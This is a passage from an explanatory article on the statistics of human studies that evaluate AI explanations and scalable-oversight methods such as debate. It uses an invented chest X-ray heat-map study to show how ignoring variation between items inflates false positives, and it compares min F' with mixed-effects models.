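# Statistical validity of human studies that evaluate AI explanations and oversight

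## What these studies test and what their conclusions are meant to cover

In human studies of AI explanations and oversight, people work with an AI system's output while researchers measure how well they understand it, use it or catch its mistakes. The researchers compare a group that gets extra help, such as an explanation of the AI's answer, with a group that gets a different kind of help or none. They usually draw a conclusion about the help in general, for example that a type of explanation improves accuracy or that a debate between two AI systems leads people to the right answer. Statistical validity concerns whether the data support such a broad conclusion. This depends in large part on how many images, questions or cases the participants judged and how the analysis treated them, which get less attention than the number of participants.

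An item is an image, question, case or claim that a participant judges (psychologists often call it a stimulus). The condition is what the experiment varies, such as whether participants see an explanation.

### Studies of explanations and studies of oversight

Explanation studies mostly ask people either to predict what the AI will do or to do its job with its help. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which areas of an image weighed most in an AI's classification. In some of the tasks, participants predict the AI's answer or whether it will be right. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), for example, people guessed which of two labels an AI had given to each of 89 images. In other tasks, participants report what the image shows, with the AI as an adviser. Studies typically measure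 accuracy, and sometimes speed or agreement with the AI. The number of participants can be large, as in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which had 1,150 online participants.

Oversight studies are part of research on scalable oversight, which develops methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check alone. Participants act as judges of answers. For example, they might answer a question about a long story they have not read or decide whether code contains an error. Some judges work unaided, while others get a written critique of the answer or an AI assistant to consult. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, while in consultancy a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Researchers already know the correct answers, so they can score the judges' decisions.

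### Ten X-rays and a heat map

An invented example shows which conclusions such data can support. A research team shows 200 people the same 10 chest X-rays, each with an AI's diagnosis. Half of the people, chosen at random, also see a heat map. Everyone says whether each patient has pneumonia. Each group has 100 people, so the number who answer correctly for a given X-ray is also the percentage.

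| X-ray | Correct without heat map | Correct with heat map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 72 | +24 |
| 2 | 55 | 74 | +19 |
| 3 | 62 | 77 | +15 |
| 4 | 70 | 81 | +11 |
| 5 | 58 | 66 | +8 |
| 6 | 88 | 92 | +4 |
| 7 | 93 | 94 | +1 |
| 8 | 41 | 38 | −3 |
| 9 | 66 | 59 | −7 |
| 10 | 69 | 57 | −12 |
| Mean | 65 | 71 | +6 |

The team reports that heat maps improve accuracy, without limiting the claim to the 200 people, the ten X-rays, the one AI model behind the diagnoses, or the task of spotting pneumonia. Such wording is familiar in the field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) contrasts "unrestricted" sentences, such as "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'", with "restricted" versions in the past tense about "participants". Even the restricted version of that sentence narrows only the people, since it still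 refers to "explanations" without specifying which ones or on what material.

Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* describes the problem as a mismatch between the observations a verbal claim covers and those a statistical test covers. The claim implicitly covers every situation that would count as a test of it, while the analyst determines what the statistical test covers by deciding what to treat as a sample. The inference from the test to the claim holds only to the extent that the two sets match.

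The usual test in the heat-map study is a by-participant analysis. The team calculates each person's score over the ten X-rays and compares the two groups of 100 scores. The variance, which is the average squared distance of a score from the group's mean, measures how much people's scores differ. Suppose it is 225 in each group. Its square root, the standard deviation, is then 15 percentage points. The 6-point gap between the groups would change somewhat with a new set of 200 people, and the standard error estimates how much it typically varies from one set to another. Here the standard error is 15 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.1 points, so the observed gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

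If heat maps made no difference on average for these ten X-rays, about one study in 200 would find a gap at least that large in either direction. That probability, 0.005, is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, which here means getting a p-value below 0.05. This study's power is about 80% if the true effect is 6 points, but only about 30% if it is 3 points.

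All of these figures are calculated from differences between people's scores. The standard error of 2.1 points estimates how much the gap would change if the team repeated the study with new people and *the same ten X-rays*. It does not account for how much the gap would change with ten different X-rays.

The ten differences in the last column of the table give some idea of that. If we treat them as the data, their standard deviation is 11.6 points, so the standard error is 11.6/√10, or about 3.7 points. The same 6-point gap is now 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.14. Part of the spread is noise, because with 100 people per group the differences would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points even if the heat map helped equally on every X-ray. Subtracting that noise in squared units (11.6² − 6.2² ≈ 96) leaves a real spread of nearly 10 points. The 96 is the item-by-condition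 variance, which measures how much the effect of the condition differs from item to item.

Adding participants would barely help. With 2,000 participants, the by-participant standard error drops to 0.7 points, but the standard error from the ten X-rays drops only to about 3.2. Yarkoni discusses a real case in which 31 sites repeated a well-known memory experiment with over 2,000 people. The experiment tested whether describing a criminal's face in words makes people worse at recognizing it later, and every site used the same video. Yarkoni argues that, strictly speaking, the result shows that the effect exists for at least one video of one face followed by one line-up.

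### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

A factor is a random effect when the analysis treats its tested levels as a sample from a larger population, and a fixed effect when the conclusion covers only the tested levels. The by-participant test treats people as random and X-rays as fixed. Yarkoni's working rule is that a factor is random if researchers could replace its levels in a repeat study and still be asking the same question. People and X-rays are both random by this rule, and *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a repeat study draw a new sample of each. The presence or absence of a heat map is fixed, because replacing it would change the question. The team surely wants to generalize over AI models too, but it used only one, and no analysis can estimate variation among models from a single model.

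X-rays can differ in overall difficulty and in how much the heat map helps. X-ray 7 is easy and X-ray 8 is hard in both conditions, and a random intercept in a statistical model allows for such differences. The heat map helps a great deal on X-ray 1 but seems to hurt on X-ray 10, and a random slope allows for such differences in the effect of the condition. People have intercepts and slopes too. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people gave ratings both with and without explanations. The average gain in perceived understanding was 0.35, and the standard deviation of that gain among people was 0.49, so explanations probably did nothing for a fair number of them. This calculation isn't possible for the heat-map study because nobody in it worked under both conditions.

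Which of these differences matter depends on the study's design. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) classifies designs by whether people and items are crossed with the condition (each appears in every condition) or nested in it (each appears in only one). In the heat-map study, people are nested and X-rays are crossed. Crossing the X-rays helps a lot because an easy X-ray raises both groups' scores equally. Differences in difficulty therefore cancel out of the comparison, but differences in slope remain.

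If the team had given X-rays 1 to 5 to one group and 6 to 10 to the other, differences in difficulty would not have cancelled out. Without a heat map, people score 59% on the first five and 71% on the last five, a gap twice as large as the effect under study. Some comparisons require this layout. Müller reports that saliency maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong in AI-focused tasks, and only when it was right in image-focused tasks. A given AI's prediction for a given image is either right or wrong, so comparing the two cases means comparing different images. Debate studies are a mixed case, because the same question can appear with and without a debate, but each debate transcript belongs to only one condition.

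### When one item stands for a whole category

The concern is much older than research on AI explanations. It began in the study of language, where experimenters tested people on a few dozen words and drew conclusions about words in general. E. B. Coleman questioned in 1964 whether such results would hold for other words, and Herbert Clark made the objection famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), applied the argument to social psychology and added the objection, in some ways more serious, that researchers who use too few items may not know what they have found even within their own study.

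Wells and Windschitl's point concerns construct validity, which is whether an experiment's manipulation represents the cause that the researchers name. Suppose one man and one woman ask hundreds of strangers for directions, and the man gets more help. The cause might be gender or any other difference between these two people. They hold that the functional sample size is then 1, however many strangers took part. The remedy is stimulus sampling, which means using several items from each category.

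They illustrate the danger with research on child witnesses. Some studies had found children less credible than adults and others had found them more credible, but most had used only one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues had people rate 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. The single-witness studies had therefore compared a particular child with a particular adult, and such a comparison can even get the direction wrong. In one of their scenarios, adults are more credible on average and the two distributions overlap by half, yet a randomly chosen child is more credible than a randomly chosen adult in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. Having more participants rate the same two witnesses makes that error more likely to reach statistical significance.

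Researchers easily overlook the problem. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychologists a description of the directions study and asked them to identify its flaws. When the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", 8% of the faculty members who replied mentioned that there was only one of each. When it used the accomplices' names, 63% did.

Wells and Windschitl exempt designs in which the same item appears in every condition, so the ten X-rays raise only the older worry about whether results generalize to other items. The heat map is a more serious problem because the team used only one method of drawing heat maps on one AI model. The study therefore can't separate the effect of heat maps in general from the effect of that method's peculiarities, such as bright colours that perhaps make people look longer. Studies that use a single critic's style of writing or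 a single pair of debaters have the same problem. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, goes further, arguing that researchers should choose items chiefly to make sure that an effect arises for the hypothesized reason, and only secondarily for their resemblance to items left out.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Heat maps improve accuracy" could mean that they raised average accuracy on these ten X-rays, that they raise it on average for X-rays like these, or that they raise it on every X-ray. The by-participant test supports the claim about these ten. The evidence for X-rays like these is suggestive at best, because the differences in accuracy on the ten X-rays give a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +14 points, which includes zero. If the X-rays were a random sample, intervals calculated this way would contain the true average difference in 95% of such studies.

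The claim about every X-ray looks false, though there are too few data to identify a particular X-ray on which the heat map does harm. Even the 12-point loss on X-ray 10 is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, the heat map does harm on roughly a quarter of X-rays. Simonsohn points out that effects need not follow a bell curve. In one study that Simonsohn re-examined, the average effect over 20 pairs of short stories was highly significant, yet nearly half of the pairs did not show the effect.

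Anyone who relies on an oversight method will apply it to new cases, so an effect on the tested items is of little use alone, except as proof that the method can work. The average effect over similar items is the right measure when there are many cases and each mistake does little harm, as in sorting routine answers. It is a poor guide when a single missed error could do great harm, because an average gain of 6 points is compatible with worse judgments on a quarter of cases, and those may be the cases where the AI is wrong and persuasive. Relying on the method in such high-stakes settings requires something close to the claim that it helps on every item.

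A sample cannot prove that claim, but it can put an upper limit on the share of exceptions. Suppose the team had drawn its ten X-rays at random, measured each effect perfectly, and found that the heat map helped on all ten. The share of X-rays on which the map fails to help could still be as high as 26%, because ten random draws would all miss a group of that size about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 X-rays with no failures, and enough people judging each one to tell a failure from noise.

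## Why ignoring differences between items produces false positives

In the heat-map study, the standard error was 2.1 points in the by-participant test, but about 3.7 points when calculated from the ten X-rays' own differences. The by-participant standard error is too small for a claim about other X-rays. A short derivation shows by how much, which lets us calculate how often the test will produce a false positive when the average effect is zero.

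### The term that the by-participant test leaves out

Suppose n people judge m items with an explanation, and n other people judge the same m items without one. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score is then the average for its condition plus several independent departures from that average:

- a person part, because some people are better at the task, with variance V(person);
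- an item part, because some items are easier, with variance V(item);
- in the explanation group only, an item-by-condition part, because the explanation helps more on some items than on others, with variance V(item-by-condition);
- a residual, which covers everything else, such as lucky guesses or one person's particular trouble with one item, with variance V(residual).

The variance of the difference between the two groups' average scores follows from two rules. The average of k independent quantities has 1/k of the variance of a single one, and the variance of the difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

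Each group has its own n people, so the person parts contribute V(person)/n twice. Each group also has its own nm residuals, which contribute V(residual)/(nm) twice. The item parts cancel, because both groups judged the same items. The item-by-condition parts do not cancel, because only one group has them. Their average over m items has variance V(item-by-condition)/m, and n does not enter into it, since all n people in the group met the same m items. The variance of the difference between the groups is therefore

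**2V(person)/n + 2V(residual)/(nm) + V(item-by-condition)/m**

The by-participant test estimates this variance from the spread of people's average scores within each group. Everyone in a group judged the same items, so the item and item-by-condition parts shift all their averages equally and leave the spread unchanged. The variance of those averages is therefore V(person) + V(residual)/m. The test doubles this and divides it by n, which gives the first two terms of the formula and omits the third.

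*Random Item Slope Regression* (Donnellan, Usami and Murayama, 2023) proves the same result for anything that varies between people, such as age, when everyone answers the same items. Judd and colleagues' formula for this layout also reduces to the one above, after a change in how they code the conditions.

In the heat-map study, the first two terms sum to 4.5 squared points (about 2.1 squared). The item-by-condition variance was 96, so the third term is 9.6. The total is 14.1, and its square root is about 3.8 points. The by-participant test included less than a third of the variance that matters when generalizing the result to other X-rays.

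### How often the test errs

This example uses round numbers close to those of the heat-map study. When 70% of people get an item right, the variance of their answers to it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.01 of that is V(person), meaning that ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the other 0.20 is V(residual). Suppose also that the explanation has no average effect over all items of this kind, but its effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so V(item-by-condition) is also 0.01.

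With 100 people per group and 10 items, the three terms are 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0010. The test includes only the first two, which give a standard error of 2.4 points, so any gap above 4.8 points (1.96 standard errors) counts as significant. All three terms sum to 0.0016, so the true standard error is 4 points. A gap of 4.8 points is only 1.2 true standard errors from zero, and chance produces one at least that large about 23% of the time, nearly five times the nominal rate of 5%.

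Larger groups raise the false-positive rate. With 400 people per group, the standard error the test calculates falls to 1.2 points, so a gap of 2.4 points is significant. But the true standard error falls only to 3.4 points, and the false-positive rate rises to about 48%. The table gives the rates for other study sizes, using the same variances and a normal approximation.

| People per group | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items |
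|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 100 | 23% | 13% | 8% |
| 400 | 48% | 32% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 49% | 28% |

The researchers draw their ten items only once, and the average effect on those ten will almost never be exactly zero, even if the average over all items is. Here it is typically about 3 points above or below zero. The more people take part, the more precisely the study measures this accidental effect, and the more likely the result is to be statistically significant. That result is correct for the ten items, but the researchers mistake it for an effect of explanations in general. Donnellan and colleagues point out that the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the number of people grows without limit. They suggest that a small but significant effect in a large sample should raise suspicion.

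This pattern appeared in real data from 564 people who filled in standard questionnaires. Older people scored lower on a 15-item scale of self-actualization, and the by-participant analysis gave a p-value below 0.001. An analysis that let the effect of age differ between items produced the same estimate, but with a standard error twice as large and a p-value of 0.066. Two items about fear of failure and inadequacy accounted for much of the decline. The two analyses disagreed less in smaller samples drawn from the same data.

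Donnellan and colleagues also checked their proof by simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 72 combinations of settings, with 100 to 1,000 people, 5 to 20 items, and no, moderate or high variation in the effect between items. The true average effect was always zero. Where the effect varied between items, their formula implies false-positive rates from about 6% (100 people, 20 items, moderate variation) to about 73% (1,000 people, 5 items, high variation). Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistent a scale's items are with each other, barely reflected this variation. With five items, it fell only from 0.64 with no variation to 0.62 with high variation.

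These false-positive rates all depend on the item-by-condition variance, and the 10-point spread used here is an assumption. Donnellan and colleagues express this variance as a share of the variance in single answers, leaving out item difficulty. A 10-point spread is only about 1.2% on that scale, so even a small share can produce many false positives. In their data, the share reached 1.4% for age and 1.0% for gender. It never exceeded 0.12% for the one factor they assigned at random, a mood induction in which people looked at pleasant or neutral pictures. A share of 0.12% would mean a spread of about 3 points in the example, and the false-positive rates with 10 items would be about 7% for 100 people per group and 13% for 400.

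The mood result is only partly reassuring. There is little reason for a few pleasant pictures to change anyone's answer to any item in a personality questionnaire. But explanations of an AI's answers differ from item to item, and one may be clear and correct while the next is misleading, so there is an obvious reason for their effect to vary.

### Which hypothesis is the test wrong about?

Suppose that an explanation changes nobody's accuracy on any item. Then V(item-by-condition) is zero, so the third term is also zero and the by-participant test has the intended 5% false positive rate. This is true whether the study uses ten items or one, as long as the same items appear in both conditions. A significant result from such a study is therefore sound evidence that the explanation affects accuracy on at least some of the items.

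The test is also valid for the average effect on the tested items, however much the effect varies among them. Donnellan and colleagues point out that a researcher who cares only about the particular questions in a questionnaire has no false-positive problem. But the test too often rejects the hypothesis that the average effect over *all items of that kind* is zero. In the example with 400 people per group, a significant result usually reflects a real average effect on the ten items that doesn't extend to other items of that kind.

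Ignoring differences between items also makes confidence intervals too narrow, because they use the same standard error as the test. This happens whatever the true average effect is, so the problem remains even though an explanation that helps on some items and hurts on others is unlikely to have an average effect of exactly zero. With ten items, a by-participant 95% interval contains the true average effect about 77% of the time with 100 people per group, and about 52% of the time with 400.

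A significant result from the by-participant test is also weak evidence of a real average effect. With 400 people per group and ten items, the test is significant about 79% of the time when the true average effect is 5 points, and 48% of the time when it is zero. A significant result is thus only about 1.7 times as likely if there is a 5-point effect as if there is none. With a valid test that had the same 79% power, it would be about 16 times as likely.

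### When each item appears in only one condition

If each group judges its own set of m items, differences in difficulty no longer cancel out. Each set's average difficulty has variance V(item)/m, where V(item) is the variance in difficulty without an explanation. This adds a further 2V(item)/m to the variance of the difference between groups, assuming difficulty is unrelated to how much the explanation helps. The by-participant test omits this term too, because everyone in a group judges the same items.

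This term is often the larger of the two. In the heat-map study, the X-rays differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that spread, ten items per condition and 100 people per group, the test gives a false positive about 54% of the time. The rate is still about 50% if the explanation has no effect on any item, so a significant result is not good evidence that the explanation did anything.

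*Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation* (DeBruine and Barr, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who asks whether the faces of people born on even-numbered days look more trustworthy than those of people born on odd-numbered days. The date of birth surely makes no difference, but any two small sets of faces will differ a little, and with enough raters that difference will become statistically significant. A study that compares images on which an AI is right with images on which it is wrong risks the same false positive.

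Judd and colleagues classify such designs with a code. The first letter shows whether people are crossed with the condition (C) or nested in it (N), and the second shows the same for items. The rest of the code shows whether everyone judges the same items. There are ten combinations, plus some variants. The table lists those most relevant to studies of explanations and oversight, where m is the number of items in each condition.

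| Design | Code | What the by-participant test omits |
|---|---|---|
| Each person works in one condition, and every item appears in both | NCC | V(item-by-condition)/m |
| Each person judges every item in both conditions | CCC | V(item-by-condition)/m |
| Each person judges half the items with an explanation and half without, and the halves are swapped for other people | Counterbalanced | V(item-by-condition)/m |
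| Each person works in both conditions, but each item appears in only one | CNC | V(item-by-condition)/m + 2V(item)/m |
| Each person and each item appears in only one condition | NNC | V(item-by-condition)/m + 2V(item)/m |
| Each person works in one condition and gets a separate set of items | NNNP | Nothing |

In the last design, differences between items contribute to the differences between people's average scores, so the by-participant test accounts for them. The problem therefore comes from participants sharing items. If each of the 200 people in the main example judged a separate set of ten X-rays, the true standard error would fall from 4 points to about 2.6 with no extra work for participants, but the researchers would need 2,000 X-rays.

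Debate studies can fall between two rows of the table. If a question appears under both debate and consultancy, its difficulty cancels out when the conditions are compared. But if all the judges in a condition read the same transcript for that question, differences in transcript quality do not cancel out. A debater who argues badly on one question lowers the score of every judge who reads that debate. Chance variation in the quality of each question's two transcripts therefore adds to the item-by-condition variance, and recruiting more judges does not average it out.

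### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) proposed a remedy for language research long before software made the full calculation easy. Schuurman (2011) summarizes the method in seminar slides. The method uses F, the standard test statistic in the analysis of variance. With two conditions, F is the squared difference between their averages divided by the estimated variance of that difference.

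F1 is the F statistic from the by-participant analysis. F2 is the F statistic from the by-item analysis, which averages over people for each item and then tests those averages. Each analysis treats either people or items as random and ignores the sampling of the other, so F1 omits V(item-by-condition)/m from the formula and F2 omits 2V(person)/n.

A statistic called F′ takes both into account. Clark's practical suggestion was min F′, the lowest value that F′ could have, because it needs only the two ordinary results:

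min F′ = (F1 × F2)/(F1 + F2)

The formula is easier to understand through its reciprocal: 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2. F1 and F2 have the same squared difference in the numerator, so min F′ divides that squared difference by the sum of their two variances. The sum includes every term that belongs in the denominator, but it counts the residual term twice because that term appears in both analyses, which makes min F′ conservative.

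For the ten X-rays, F1 is 8.0 and F2 is 2.7, so min F′ is 2.0. Its p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data went into estimating the variances. If n1 and n2 are the error degrees of freedom of F1 and F2, those of min F′ are (F1 + F2)²/(F1²/n2 + F2²/n1). Here n1 is 198 and n2 is 9, so min F′ has about 16 error degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.18, compared with 0.005 from the by-participant test. Readers can do this calculation for any published study that reports both F1 and F2.

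Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how these tests perform. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which would be at least half the time for a 5% test. Min F′ was usually very close to F′, but both were very conservative when items varied little or when the treatment affected everyone alike. According to the formula for crossed items, if the effect in the main example did not vary between items, min F′ would produce false positives only about 1% of the time and would therefore miss many real effects.

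Many language researchers compromised by reporting an effect only if F1 and F2 were both significant. Forster and Dickinson found that this does not hold the error rate to its intended level either, because both tests can be significant even when the combined uncertainty is larger than either test allows for. In the example with 100 people per group and ten items, requiring both lets through about 7% of null effects. In the worst case for large samples, where people and items contribute equally and the residual is negligible, it lets through about 17%, which is still far better than F1 alone.

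In a study from Schuurman's slides, people judged whether sentences were grammatical after exposure to either the same sentences or others with a similar structure, with 12 sentences of each type. The difference between the two types was significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but not significant by min F′ (p = 0.195).

The slides also include an objection from the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers. He argues that F1 is enough if researchers carefully match the items in the two conditions, or counterbalance them so that each item appears in both, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. Raaijmakers is right about difficulty, which is the 2V(item)/m term, but counterbalancing does not remove V(item-by-condition)/m. F1 is enough for a claim about other items only if the effect is also much the same on every item, which researchers have to check.

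*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by the same researchers as the 2017 classification, shows that leaving out either people or items produces substantial bias, and it reanalyses three well-known data sets from social psychology. It proposes a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the variance components together and so makes F1, F2 and min F′ unnecessary.

### The limit on power

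A correct test removes the excess false positives, but a study with few items can still detect only large effects. As n grows, the first two terms of the formula shrink towards zero, while the third does not change. With ten items and an effect whose standard deviation across items is 10 points, the standard error cannot fall below 10/√10, or about 3.2 points.

Suppose the explanation raises accuracy by 5 points on average. With ten items, a test that uses the correct standard error detects this about 24% of the time with 100 people per group, 31% with 400, and 35% with unlimited people. These figures are normal approximations and are slightly too high, because in practice researchers must also estimate the variation among items from the same ten items. Accounting for this lowers the 35% to about 29%. Fifty items and 100 people per group would give a power of about 63%, more than any number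 of people could achieve with ten items.

The usual power calculation ignores differences between items because it uses the by-participant standard error. For the heat-map study, it gave 80% power to detect a 6-point effect. The correct figure is about 36% if the effect is meant to be an average over X-rays beyond those in the study.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014) showed that such a ceiling on statistical power is typical when everyone responds to the same items. In Judd and colleagues' example, each item appears in only one condition, the true effect is half a standard deviation (conventionally a medium effect in psychology), and differences between items make up 30% of the total variance. Their formula implies that power cannot exceed about 20% with 8 items in total, or about 70% with 32, however many people take part. Such small sets are common in some fields.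 Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-imaging studies, remarks that most researchers would question a comparison of 5 highly variable people with 5 others, yet many routinely compare sets of stimuli that are just as small.

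Repeating a study with the same items only adds participants, so it doesn't raise the limit that the number of items places on statistical power. Reusing the same items can also mislead a whole literature. Psychologists once studied the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of that research relied on a single set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

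## Mixed-effects models and the dispute over treating items as a random sample

A mixed-effects model replaces min F′ with a single regression on the individual judgements, so it needs no averaging and handles missing answers better. But the result depends on which random effects the analyst includes, and some choices repeat the by-participant test's mistake of ignoring variation between items.

### The model for one judgement

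Suppose a person judges an item and is either right or wrong. A logistic model predicts the log-odds of a right answer, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) when the probability is p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 90% has 2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can add effects together without ever predicting a probability above 100%. The model is

**log-odds(correct) = b₀ + P₀ + I₀ + (b₁ + P₁ + I₁) × condition**

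where the condition is 0 without an explanation and 1 with one. The other terms are:

- b₀, the log-odds of a right answer without an explanation, for a typical person and a typical item;
- b₁, the fixed effect of the explanation for a typical person and item, which is what the study sets out to test;
- P₀, the person's random intercept, which is positive for people who are good at the task;
- I₀, the item's random intercept, which is positive for easy items;
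- P₁, the person's random slope, which is positive for people whom explanations help more than usual;
- I₁, the item's random slope, which is positive for items on which the explanation helps more than usual.

Suppose b₀ = 0.7 and b₁ = 0.3, and a fairly able person (P₀ = 0.4, P₁ = 0) judges a hard X-ray (I₀ = −0.9) that has an unusually helpful heat map (I₁ = 0.6). Without the heat map, the log-odds of a right answer are 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.2, a 55% probability. With it, they are 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, a 75% probability. The model has no residual term because the probability already accounts for the remaining randomness in each answer.

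The model assumes that each random effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width. It can also estimate correlations between random effects. For example, I₀ and I₁ are negatively correlated if explanations help most on hard items.

The study's design determines which terms we can estimate. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recommend a random intercept for any person or item with more than one observation, and a random slope for any with more than one observation in each condition. In the heat-map study, 100 people judged each X-ray in each condition, so the X-rays need slopes. Each person worked in only one condition, so P₁ drops out. If each X-ray had appeared in only one condition, I₁ would drop out too, and I₀ would have to account for all the differences between X-rays.

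How much an effect varies between items also depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises accuracy by 12 percentage points from 50%, but by less than 4 points from 90%. In the heat-map study, accuracy rose by 8 points on X-ray 5 (from 58% to 66%) and by 4 points on X-ray 6 (from 88% to 92%), yet the gain in log-odds was larger for X-ray 6, at 0.45 against 0.34. Some of the variation between items in percentage points may therefore come from easy items having little room to improve.

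### Why a random intercept for items is not enough

When the same items appear in both conditions, I₀ cancels out of the comparison but I₁ does not, and the variance of I₁ is the item-by-condition variance. A model with intercepts only sets I₁ to zero for every item, so it omits the same term as the by-participant test, V(item-by-condition)/m. For the heat-map study, its standard error would be about 2.1 points, as before, instead of 3.8. A paper can therefore truthfully report "random effects for participants and items" even if its test supports conclusions about only the ten X-rays in the study.

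Barr and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating 100,000 experiments for each layout. Each experiment had 24 people, 12 or 24 items and no average effect, and every person worked in both conditions. The table gives the false-positive rates of tests meant to have a rate of 5%. The "maximal" model includes every random intercept and slope that the design allows.

| Analysis | Same items in both conditions (12 / 24 items) | Different items in each condition (12 / 24 items) |
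|---|---|---|
| Min F′ | 2.7% / 3.1% | 4.4% / 4.5% |
| Maximal model | 5.9% / 5.6% | 7.0% / 5.8% |
| By-participant test | 17.6% / 13.9% | 42.1% / 33.9% |
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% / 49.8% | 10.2% / 11.1% |

When each condition has its own items, adding an item intercept removes most of the by-participant test's excess false positives. When the conditions share the same items, the intercepts-only model is far worse than the by-participant test. Both ignore I₁, but the intercepts-only model also ignores P₁, the differences in how people respond to the condition. If each person works in only one condition, as in the heat-map study, P₁ drops out and the two analyses are about equally bad.

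The rates of 44% and 50% should not be taken as estimates for real studies, because Barr and colleagues drew the variances of the slopes from the same range as the residual variance. The effect of the condition therefore typically varied between items about as much as single answers varied by chance. In the main example of the previous section, the residual variance was 20 times the item-by-condition variance. The simulation does establish that omitting real slopes makes a test less conservative, which some researchers still get backwards. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports a user study in which people rated clinical case descriptions on a three-point scale. The analysis includes a random intercept for participants but no slopes for the condition, and the paper describes this choice as "more conservative". The main contrasts were at least 16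 standard errors from zero, so the correct standard error would have to be about eight times larger to change the conclusion.

Intercepts-only models are common. Barr and colleagues found 20 articles with mixed-effects models in one psycholinguistics journal. Six used random intercepts only, six did not describe their random effects, and three used the maximal model. *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) reports a logistic model of right and wrong answers much like the one above. The researchers tried random slopes but returned to intercepts only for simplicity and stability. Statisticians have long argued about how many slopes a data set can support.

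### Maximal and simpler models

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model for any study that tests a hypothesis chosen in advance. They reason that the random effects should follow from the study's design, which researchers know. Researchers could instead test each slope and drop any that is not significant, but a small study may lack the power to detect a slope that is real and large enough to matter.

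Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, object that maximal models often have more parameters than the data can support, because the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of conditions. In their main example, 56 people followed spoken instructions about 32 items. The experiment varied three things, so the maximal model had 73 variances and correlations to estimate. The software produced plausible-looking estimates, but a check of their structure showed that the data could not support so many. Bates and colleagues removed everything that did not improve the fit, which left only the two intercepts, one slope and one correlation. They also simplified the models for three more experiments that Barr and colleagues had analysed. In all four cases, the conclusions about the average effects stayed the same.

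That is reassuring about those four experiments, though in the main example the only slope kept was an item slope. The effect of the instructions differed between items, and a model with only intercepts would not have captured that difference. The objection about the number of parameters also has less force for most studies of explanations, because they compare two conditions. If people and items are both crossed with the condition, the maximal model has six variances and correlations, and the model for the heat-map study needs four.

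Unnecessary random slopes reduce power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 items in which the effect was the same for every person and item. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the intercepts-only model, which was the correct model here. When there was no effect, the maximal model gave a false positive only 3% of the time, so it was stricter than intended.

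They propose starting with the maximal model and simplifying it step by step, stopping when removing another term would significantly worsen the fit at a lenient threshold of 0.2. In their simulations, this gave more power than the maximal model when the slopes were small, with similar false-positive rates. It works partly because the slopes that raise the false-positive rate most when omitted are also the easiest to detect. In the main example, with 100 people per group, ten items and a 10-point spread in the effect across items, omitting the item slope gives 23% false positives, and a simple chi-square test at the 5% level would detect the slope about 85% of the time. With a 5-point spread, the test would detect the slope just 32% of the time (58% at the lenient threshold), but omitting it gives only 10% false positives.

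This protection fails when there are very few items. With three items and the original 10-point spread, leaving out the item slope gives 27% false positives, and the 5% test would fail to detect the slope more than half the time. Since explanations vary in quality, the safer default for studies of explanations and oversight is to keep the item slope and use the data to choose the other random effects.

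### Failed convergence and small sets of items

The software fits a mixed-effects model by trying successive values until the fit stops improving. Sometimes it never settles on an answer, which statisticians call a failure to converge. Researchers deal with this in many ways. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists several, including simplifying the model by removing slopes at random until the software finishes, and ignoring the error messages.

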